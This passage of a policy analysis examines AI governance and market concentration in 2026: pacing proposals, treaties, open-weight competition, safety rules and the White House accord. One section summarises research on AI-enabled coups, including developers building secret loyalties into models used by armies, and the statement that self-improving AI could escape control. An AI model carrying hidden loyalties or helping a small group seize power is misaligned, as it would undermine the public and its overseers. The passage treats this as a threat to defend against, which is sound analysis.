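- Common limits among democracies: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wanted government support for this, including an antitrust waiver.
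- Coordination with authoritarian governments: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with countries such as China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them. He also expected that evaluators earning a fifth as much as Anthropic's staff would eventually apply for jobs there. He preferred Lina Khan's approach, in which the FTC would hold the companies liable for harm.

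Amodei had already asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory. In November he made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. This answers Karpf's complaint about compulsion, but it doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators or who could order a company to stop when they found something wrong. Amodei still called halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

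*America First*, a post in the newsletter mtslive, questions that fear, suggesting that the United States might be able to slow down alone because no other country can build a frontier model. An American slowdown would also delay Chinese developers if the House committees were right that they rely heavily on abilities taken from American models, but would give them time to catch up if Moonshot's denial was true.

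Critics on the other side think an agreement among democracies would cover too little. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance has to extend beyond one coalition. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the subject in their September talks. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is much less than a common limit.

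### A treaty, an inspectorate or a single project

The international proposals would leave very different numbers of companies at the frontier.

| Proposal | Frontier developers that would remain | Who would control them |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty capping training | None while the cap lasts, but many smaller developers | Governments, led by the United States and China |
| Inspection agency | As many as pass its tests, probably few | Their present owners, subject to the agency's veto |
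| Single joint project | One | The governments that take part |

The MIRI treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. By the same rough calculation as before, a run of that size costs about $1.4 million, so universities and start-ups could still train models, but OpenAI and Google could not train larger ones. This treats large and small developers more equally than most safety proposals. But the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which open-weights advocates would see as control over what programmers may study and publish. The drafters would reply that a cap on computing becomes less effective if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it.

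The drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. Their treaty would instead forbid training existing models further with more than 10^23 operations. This would prevent large improvements but not the removal of safeguards, which the House committees found could cost a few thousand dollars. At $2 an hour, $5,000 buys less than a twentieth of the computing the cap allows. So even this severe treaty would come too late to prevent some misuse of published models.

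Albert Wenger, a venture investor, proposed a simpler limit in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would cap the gigawatts of new data centres that each could build. Inspectors could easily check compliance, but the cap would make existing data centres more valuable, and nobody could build enough new ones to challenge their owners. Antitrust progressives would have good reason to object unless the owners also had to sell computing power to rivals on fair terms.

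Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the danger in the long run, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. A treaty that included China would answer part of that objection, but they think one has no realistic chance in the near future.

An inspection agency would leave companies in private hands. Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2023 and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing would have to accept inspections and audits, and the agency could restrict what the project released. The Toda Peace Institute wants such an agency to draw legitimacy from beyond any single coalition, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set its standards.

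Altman has since suggested a weaker institution. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, he loosely compared an international body for setting AI norms to the organisation that governs internet domain names, and told lawmakers that the state should pay for safety tests instead of making models wait for approval. A body that could only set norms would hinder new entrants less, but it could not stop a dangerous release.

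The nuclear comparison also illustrates the critics' fear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI agency could divide companies in the same way if its standards suited the current leaders. Supporters can reply that any newcomer that passes the tests should be free to enter, but whether newcomers can do so depends on who writes the tests and whether they can afford to take them.

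Proposals for a joint project go furthest. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, in which member states would build advanced AI together, share the benefits and forbid everyone else to build it. The consortium would have no rival to race, and inspectors would have only one project to watch. A national version has supporters too. Winter and Bullock describe a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government would take over the most advanced work in a new Manhattan Project.

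All three groups have reasons to reject this. Antitrust progressives would face a state-backed monopoly, open-weights advocates would lose the freedom to build at the frontier, and ethics critics would see police and armies gain direct access to the most powerful systems. Supporters can answer that elected governments are more accountable than shareholders, but that answer is weaker if the project includes authoritarian states or works in secret.

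### Safety advocates who fear concentrated power

Some of the strongest arguments against a single project come from people who worry about catastrophic risk. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate. If AI could do their work, a small group might not need anyone else's cooperation. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only one person. Developers could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopted. A single project could also gain military and cyber abilities that nobody else could match.

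They recommend rules that forbid AI from assisting a coup, audits to find secret loyalties, and shared access to powerful capabilities so that no one group has them alone. Sharing access among several institutions is much narrower than publishing weights, but it rests on the same fear of exclusive control. That fear is also a reason not to push the argument about verification too far, since having only one frontier developer would make inspection easiest but would also make the frontier easiest to seize.

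Safety campaigners had also begun to work with groups outside their field. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America.

In November some of them criticized Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called it "not a safe AI company". The signers wrote that Anthropic was racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape control. They also accused the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and making a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

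The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement as the work of a rare coalition. The signers included Soares, Miotti and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute from the safety side, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face from the open-weights side, and Rumman Chowdhury, who has long worked on auditing algorithms for bias. Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. None of the signers named on the website lists an antitrust campaign group as an affiliation. The number of signers passed 1,000 within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026).

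Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said that the signers disagreed on almost everything but all saw a threat in any firm that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). The centre alleged, among other things, that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that the company warned the public about self-improving AI while presenting the same work to investors as an advantage.

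Amodei gives Anthropic's answer in his November essay. He argues that a leading company has more power to make competitors adopt good practices, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He admits that staying ahead also accelerates the field. The pause in general releases, reported twelve days after the statement, supports his claim that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost. It does not address the charge about power, because Anthropic chose to pause and can end the pause itself.

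The signers do not agree on a remedy. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes its president, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that Anthropic should stop pursuing self-improving AI and support a law that would make its competitors stop too. Such a law would limit Anthropic's power, but it would also forbid much of what Verdon's movement wants to build.

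## Do open weights reduce concentration?

Besides making the leading companies stop, one way to limit their power is to give everyone else a model that is nearly as good. Lina Khan and the investors at Andreessen Horowitz disagree about much else, but both expect published weights to help small firms compete. The open letter of July 2026 extended the claim to chips and cloud computing. The evidence supports the claim for everyday uses of AI models, but the support is weaker at the frontier and there is almost none for chips and cloud computing.

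### An index of concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. The 2023 guidelines from the US Justice Department and the FTC treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Suppose that four closed developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of all use of AI models. The squares of these shares add up to an index of 3,000. Five equal open suppliers then take a third of all use, and each closed developer's share shrinks by a third. The closed developers now contribute about 1,333 to the index and the open suppliers about 222, so it falls to about 1,556. But all these models run on chips, and if two chip makers split that market 90 to 10, its index is 8,200 both before and after the open suppliers arrive.

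| Invented case | Index for models | Index for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Four closed developers only | 3,000 | 8,200 |
| Five equal open suppliers take a third of use | 1,556 | 8,200 |
| One open supplier takes the whole third | 2,444 | 8,200 |
| Five open suppliers have a third of use but a tenth of revenue, and the model index counts revenue | 2,450 | 8,200 |

The index could fall to 1,556 without any closed developer losing a customer. If the four closed developers still do the same 100 units of work, and open models do 50 units that nobody used AI for before, open models do a third of the total. A lower index is therefore weak evidence that the closed developers have lost power over their existing customers.

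### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), measures each open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

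When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. It has grown daily since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. The gaps at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

The research group Epoch AI used a different index and a looser test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these trials. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three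 months for 2023 to October 2025, so open models have stayed a few months behind the leading models.

Both methods probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. Companies that make closed models also have models they haven't released.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly older open models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

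How much a delay of a few months matters depends on the work. A company that sorts customer complaints may need nothing better than last year's model, while one that uses AI for difficult professional work may pay a great deal for the newest. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, an advocate of openness, reports that Kimi K3 came first in a contest at building web pages but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 points in professional knowledge work. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time.

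Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks. So for a few months after each advance, a handful of companies are the only sellers of the newest abilities. Open weights shorten that period, which limits what the companies can earn from it, but the same companies can start another such period with their next release.

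### Who uses open models

The best public figures on use come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one API. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Of the nine most used models, six were Chinese, with 53 per cent of the total, and three were American, with 9 per cent.

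A model's nationality is only a rough guide to whether its weights are open, since some Chinese models are closed and one of the three American ones, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, is open. Mozilla counted open-weight models directly and found eight among the platform's ten most used in August.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual, though. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as the buyers who are most sensitive to a model's price and ability and who want to be able to switch. The figures leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and chatbots such as ChatGPT, which probably makes open models look more popular than they are. They also leave out models that businesses run on their own machines, which probably has the opposite effect.

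Counting tokens also gives a cheap model the same weight as an expensive one. If an open model costs 50 cents per million tokens and a closed one costs $10, an open model that handles 80 per cent of the tokens accounts for only about 17 per cent of the spending. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of spending on writing software, the task on which OpenRouter's customers spend most, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 per cent.

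Much of the usage of open models on OpenRouter is probably new, rather than taken from closed models. The platform handled about 7 trillion tokens in a comparable week of 2025, when only one Chinese model was in the top nine. A year later, the three leading American models alone handled 19 trillion. Usage of the American companies' models grew, though it might have grown faster without Chinese competition. A survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData also suggests that open models don't simply replace closed ones, since half the developers who answered used both.

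*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives one estimate of concentration in the market for running models. It puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. The paper calls the later figure moderate concentration, but the 2023 US merger guidelines would still class the market as highly concentrated. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent over the same period, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent. Even if all of DeepSeek's customers had come from OpenAI, they would explain only 13 of the 31 points OpenAI lost. Other developers took the rest, and the most prominent of them, Google and Anthropic, sell closed models. Open weights therefore contributed to the fall in concentration, but competition among closed developers may have contributed more.

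*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July study of the industry's supply chain, found a lower index on OpenRouter, about 1,150, with no supplier above 19 per cent. Concentration had risen by the November week, when two DeepSeek models together had 38 per cent of all tokens. That share alone adds about 1,470 to the index.

*State of AI* (2026) found that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-model use on the platform it studied in late 2024, and that a year later no open model had more than a quarter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads from Hugging Face became less concentrated for years, then more concentrated in 2025. Anyone can publish a model, but most users still choose one of a few, as in the third row of the invented table.

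### Prices

Open models are much cheaper than closed ones, at least by list price. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on a common index, at 60 per cent of the price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer who estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. That is one person's estimate, and a weaker model may need more attempts to finish the same job.

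It is harder to show that open models made closed ones cheaper. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model of about GPT-4's ability fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, but better chips, more efficient software and competition among closed companies would have lowered it anyway. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites the most useful evidence, a finding that open and closed models' shares of one marketplace change with their relative prices and abilities. If customers switch when the price gap widens, a closed developer has a reason to keep its prices down.

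Open weights also limit what the companies that publish them can charge. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3 and 4.6 times, which Mozilla records as the first increase in an open model's list price. Where the licence allows it, another company can run the same DeepSeek model and charge less.

This pressure falls unevenly on the leading companies. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* concludes that open models compete mainly with large firms' models, which are only part of what those firms sell, and that a firm dependent on selling models could lose its margins first. Google can make up lost model income through advertising, cloud computing and its own applications, while OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer other businesses. Free models could therefore hurt the younger companies most and strengthen the older, larger ones, an outcome few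 antitrust progressives would consider a success.

### Chips and cloud computing

Three companies had 63 per cent of the cloud market in July 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, which puts the market's concentration index at 1,410. That is lower than the 2,086 for the market in running models. But the cloud figure covers websites, databases and other ordinary business computing, so it may not reflect who controls the scarce processors that AI needs. It also counts Amazon, Google and Microsoft as separate firms in one market, and leaves out their investments in AI developers and their own AI products.

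Chips are far more concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman's lowest figure for Nvidia's share of AI processors is 80 per cent, which alone adds 6,400 to the index. Google and Amazon design their own chips and are among the most likely to take business from Nvidia, but if they did, two of the three cloud companies would be strong in chips as well as cloud computing.

In January 2025, after DeepSeek published R1, a cheap open model, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors thought AI might need fewer chips. By July it was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall. Share prices reflect many things, but the recovery fits the idea that cheaper models increase demand for computing.

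Open weights let Nvidia's rivals adapt a published model to their own processors without asking its developer, as Huawei did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. They also let independent hosts compete with the three big cloud companies to run open models. Neither effect has yet produced a challenger similar in size to Nvidia or those cloud companies.

In 2024 NTIA judged that open weights were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry", because developers would still need computing power and other resources. It thought competition among applications might increase, but warned that many open models could make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled people. No law required those companies to host open models. As an example of their interest in doing so anyway, NTIA cited a Microsoft spokesperson who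 said in 2023 that offering Meta's model alongside OpenAI's would help make Microsoft the "go-to" cloud for AI.

Events have mostly supported NTIA's view of the frontier. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the index that Mozilla used were all closed, and the next four were open. The strongest open developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, entered by training their own large models, which took money and chips, rather than by downloading someone else's weights. They did learn from each other, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 used much of DeepSeek's published design, so openness lowered the cost of entry, but entry remained expensive.

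NTIA was too cautious about the market just behind the frontier. It expected open models to help people who build applications, but open models now also compete directly with the closed developers' cheaper models. The warning about appearances still applies to the infrastructure beneath the models, because publishing a model doesn't change who owns that infrastructure, as Widder, Whittaker and West argued in *Nature*.

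### Who pays for the next free model

A published model remains available if its developer goes bankrupt, but it falls behind newer models. To keep open models three months behind the frontier, somebody must pay for a new training run every few months and then give away the resulting model.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. Scientists rely on them too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers that used a single model family and where that family was open, 60.5 per cent used a Chinese one, and Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for nearly half. Open weights have therefore made many users less dependent on a few American companies but more dependent on a few Chinese ones.

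These companies may not continue to release open weights. Yicai Global notes that Chinese developers have not earned revenue to match their models' heavy use on OpenRouter, and DeepSeek's price rise suggests that it wanted more. Khan had warned founders about firms that start open and close later. Epoch AI's database already lists two of Alibaba's stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an API. It lists Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 the same way, although Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open weights.

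American policy could also reduce the supply of open-weight models. Chinese laboratories have used overseas data centres to train on chips that export controls stop them from importing. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If officials refuse those licences, Chinese developers will have to train more slowly or use weaker chips. Better defences against distillation could slow them too. There are security reasons for both measures, but they would also protect American developers of closed models from their cheapest competitors.

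Nvidia and Amazon have a steadier reason to fund open models, since free models bring them customers for chips and servers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most used models on OpenRouter in November, and OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists a free version. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, was the best American open model and, by Raschka's measure, was 177 days behind the closed leaders. If Chinese laboratories had published nothing, the gap on 3 December would have been about six months instead of three, and the best open model would have come from Amazon, one of the three largest cloud companies. A start-up could still have used that model without Amazon's permission, but would have depended on Amazon to fund the next one.

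Governments could fund open models instead. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Training a frontier model this way would cost far more. The United States' plan for a public AI research resource asked for $2.6 billion over six years. By NTIA's figures, that is well under half of what Meta expected to spend on processors in 2024 alone. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than ability.

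### Data that would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is revenue by model across the whole market, including direct sales, consumer chatbots and private contracts. Use on privately owned machines brings model sellers no revenue, so researchers would have to survey it separately. They would also need to know what each customer used before. Open weights would directly reduce the leaders' power if most users of open models had previously paid for closed ones. If most are new to AI, open weights have widened access, but the leaders may have lost very little.

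To test how open weights affect prices, economists could track what closed developers charge in the weeks before and after a strong open model is released. They could compare prices for tasks the open model does well with prices for tasks it does badly. If prices fell only for the tasks it does well, open competition would be a likely cause.

To learn whether open weights reduce concentration in the lower layers, somebody would have to trace where open models run, on whose chips, and at what profit to the owners. Independent hosts and new chip makers might be winning a growing share of that work, in which case the signers of the July letter would be right about hosting and chips as well as models. But if AI gets cheaper while Nvidia and the three cloud companies keep their shares and their margins, open weights will have moved profits from one concentrated part of the industry to another.

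## Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

Critics in all three groups suspect that AI safety rules will be harder for newcomers to comply with than for the firms already at the frontier, adding to the difficulty of getting chips and money. Rules have had that effect in other industries. But most American laws on frontier AI exempt small firms, and the proposals large developers wrote in autumn 2026 would have done more to shield those developers from strict oversight than to shut out their rivals.

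### How a rule can favour incumbents

Suppose that the $5 million safety audit, the invented example of a fixed cost, was required every year, and that each developer would otherwise keep a tenth of its revenue as profit. The audit would wipe out the profit of a firm with $50 million in revenue and barely affect a firm with $10 billion. A legislature can spare the small firm by requiring the audit only of companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but a company's profit would then drop by $5 million when it reached that threshold. The table shows yearly profits in millions of dollars.

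| Revenue | No duty | Duty for everyone | Duty from $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| $499 million | 49.9 | 44.9 | 49.9 |
| $500 million | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| $549 million | 54.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| $10 billion | 1,000 | 995 | 995 |

A firm just below the line loses almost $5 million a year by crossing it, and has to reach $549 million to be as profitable as before. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found a similar jump in costs in France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Unusually many French firms had just under 50 employees in data from 1995 to 2007. The economists estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

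A developer that hopes to overtake OpenAI is unlikely to hold back its sales to save $5 million, so the step matters less to frontier developers than to a French workshop. A legislature can also make the step smaller by phasing duties in. LawAI, a legal research group, advised California to combine computing thresholds with tiered requirements and exemptions.

The choice of threshold matters too. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. WIRED thought a handful might, now that a competitive frontier model costs billions of dollars. A revenue threshold would also miss a start-up that raised billions and trained a dangerous model but sold nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested a threshold based on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing, which would cover that start-up but could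 also burden a challenger before it had any income.

Officials who decide which companies may operate can protect incumbents even when compliance is cheap. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson cites American airlines as an example in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026), which he says Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely. For forty years, until the late 1970s, an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states, and the board never approved a new major carrier. Airlines that flew only within California did not need the board's permission, and in the 1970s they charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines on routes of similar length.

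Standards can also favour incumbents if legislators base them on what incumbents already do. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such a rule costs those companies little, while a newcomer has to hire people to meet it. But SB 53 exempts most newcomers, and anyone can imitate a competitor's published safety plan. A standard is harder for newcomers to meet if it depends on something only large firms have, such as a permanent team of testers.

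Under liability rules, a firm worth $10 billion can pay for $500 million of damage caused by its model, but the same bill would bankrupt a firm worth $50 million. A law that required every developer to carry $500 million of insurance could therefore keep small firms out. Without that requirement, the small firm can lose only $50 million and its victims bear the rest, so it has less reason to be careful than the large firm. Jung objected that SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed, would punish "even well-meaning entrepreneurs whose models are misused". The Patriot Post column argues the opposite, that audits are a fixed cost while liability grows with what a product does. That is true of ordinary harms, which tend to rise with sales, but a single catastrophe could cost far more than a small developer is worth.

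### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The best evidence on how rules affect concentration in a digital industry comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It restricts what both small and large companies may do with personal data.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg compared the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services before and after GDPR enforcement began. A week after it began, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent. Most of the rise came from vendors that handle personal data, particularly Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the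 overall changes had faded, but they persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after, and also found that concentration rose. All the vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively little and so gained market share in advertising and analytics.

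A third study, by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law drove about a third of the apps from the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. It is hard to be sure how much of this the law caused, because Google was changing its own rules for apps in the same period. The fall in new apps is more worrying than the departures, since many of the apps that left had few users, while some of the apps that were never built might have become popular.

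These findings apply only partly to AI. An app may cost a few thousand dollars to make, so a modest legal bill can stop its developer. A frontier model costs so much to train that the same bill would hardly matter. The GDPR also lacked the kind of general exemption for small firms that SB 53 provides.

The websites' behaviour is more relevant. No regulator told them to drop small vendors, but they seem to have kept the vendors they trusted to comply or could least do without. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer one that a well-known auditor has examined, so a start-up exempt from audits because of its low revenue could still lose the sale. To win customers, it would then have to pay for the audit that the exemption was meant to spare it.

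### What AI rules cost

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated what compliance would cost. For a typical high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, it assumed a development cost of about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the development cost. A supporting study estimated that setting up a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A company with a hundred products could spread that over all of them, for at most €3,300 each, while a company with one product would spend more on the management system than on developing the product.

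Those estimates cover applications, so they are of little use for judging frontier models. For a frontier developer, the hypothetical $5 million duty would be less than 4 per cent of the roughly $140 million it costs to reach California's training threshold. Audits would have to become far more expensive to determine who could compete at the frontier. Small firms that build applications have more reason to worry about fixed costs, although most disputes about safety rules and concentration are about models.

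### Licensing

A licence adds official discretion and delay to the fixed cost. If a review takes three months, an established company can sell its older models while it waits. A newcomer that spends $30 million a month on staff and servers loses $90 million, many times the cost of the audit, and competitors may have passed it by the end. If only the open developer had to wait, the delay could also roughly double the best open model's lag behind the closed ones. A deadline for the officials would reduce this danger, particularly if the licence took effect automatically when they missed it.

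Open-weights advocates have opposed licensing most consistently. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that large companies wanted a cartel that the government would protect from start-ups and open-source competition. Antitrust progressives have no common position. Lina Khan cited pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, both licensed industries, as precedents for regulating AI.

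AI ethics critics object less to requiring companies to get permission than to the companies' influence over who grants it. In August 2023 the AI Now Institute and two other groups published *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which argued that companies should have to prove their systems are not harmful. This requirement could be stricter than the licensing Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate three months earlier, because it would also cover everyday uses of AI.

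Altman later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If licensing had been sure to protect OpenAI from competition, he would have had good reason to keep asking for it.

### Thresholds and the EU's exemption for open models

Legislators have mostly chosen threshold rules instead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares their thresholds. The table adds a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

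| Rule | Line for the model | Line for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | 10^25 training operations, or designation by officials | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 training operations | $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Michigan bill | $5 million in computing | $100 million in computing over the past year |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 training operations | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |

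The thresholds cover very different sets of companies. CSIS used estimates from Epoch AI to count three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more above 10^25. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers disclose little about their newest models. The Next Web expected Anthropic's framework to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. The European law has no company-level threshold, so Mistral would face the same strict duties as Google for a model of the same size.

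The AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from preparing the technical documentation it otherwise requires for officials and for businesses that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations.

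A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. This gives about 4 × 10^25 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which is above the line, and about 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, a strong model from the end of 2024, which is below it. European officials can still designate a model below the line as a systemic risk. The exemption helps open developers who train with less computing or stay behind the frontier, but a developer who tries to catch up by using far more computing loses it.

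Open-weights advocates had asked for such an exemption. In July 2023 Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and others urged European legislators to adjust the law's requirements to suit open-source development. Ethics critics were more worried about developers escaping the rules. That April, the AI Now Institute published a statement by more than 50 experts, including Timnit Gebru, arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose models and that their developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute made the antitrust progressives' complaint that the Act did nothing about the power of a few dominant firms, which is different from saying that it made concentration worse.

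### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies promised robust internal controls, an internal team to monitor the models, an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and names no penalty for breaking it.

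According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea for the accord and circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Both companies had signed the July letter defending open weights. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the White House lunch but did not sign the accord.

The accord had no timetable at first. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

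So far the accord places no burden on small developers, because it applies only to the companies that signed it. The more immediate problem is that it is weak. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that it lets the companies define their own oversight. Elon Musk, who signed it, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework".

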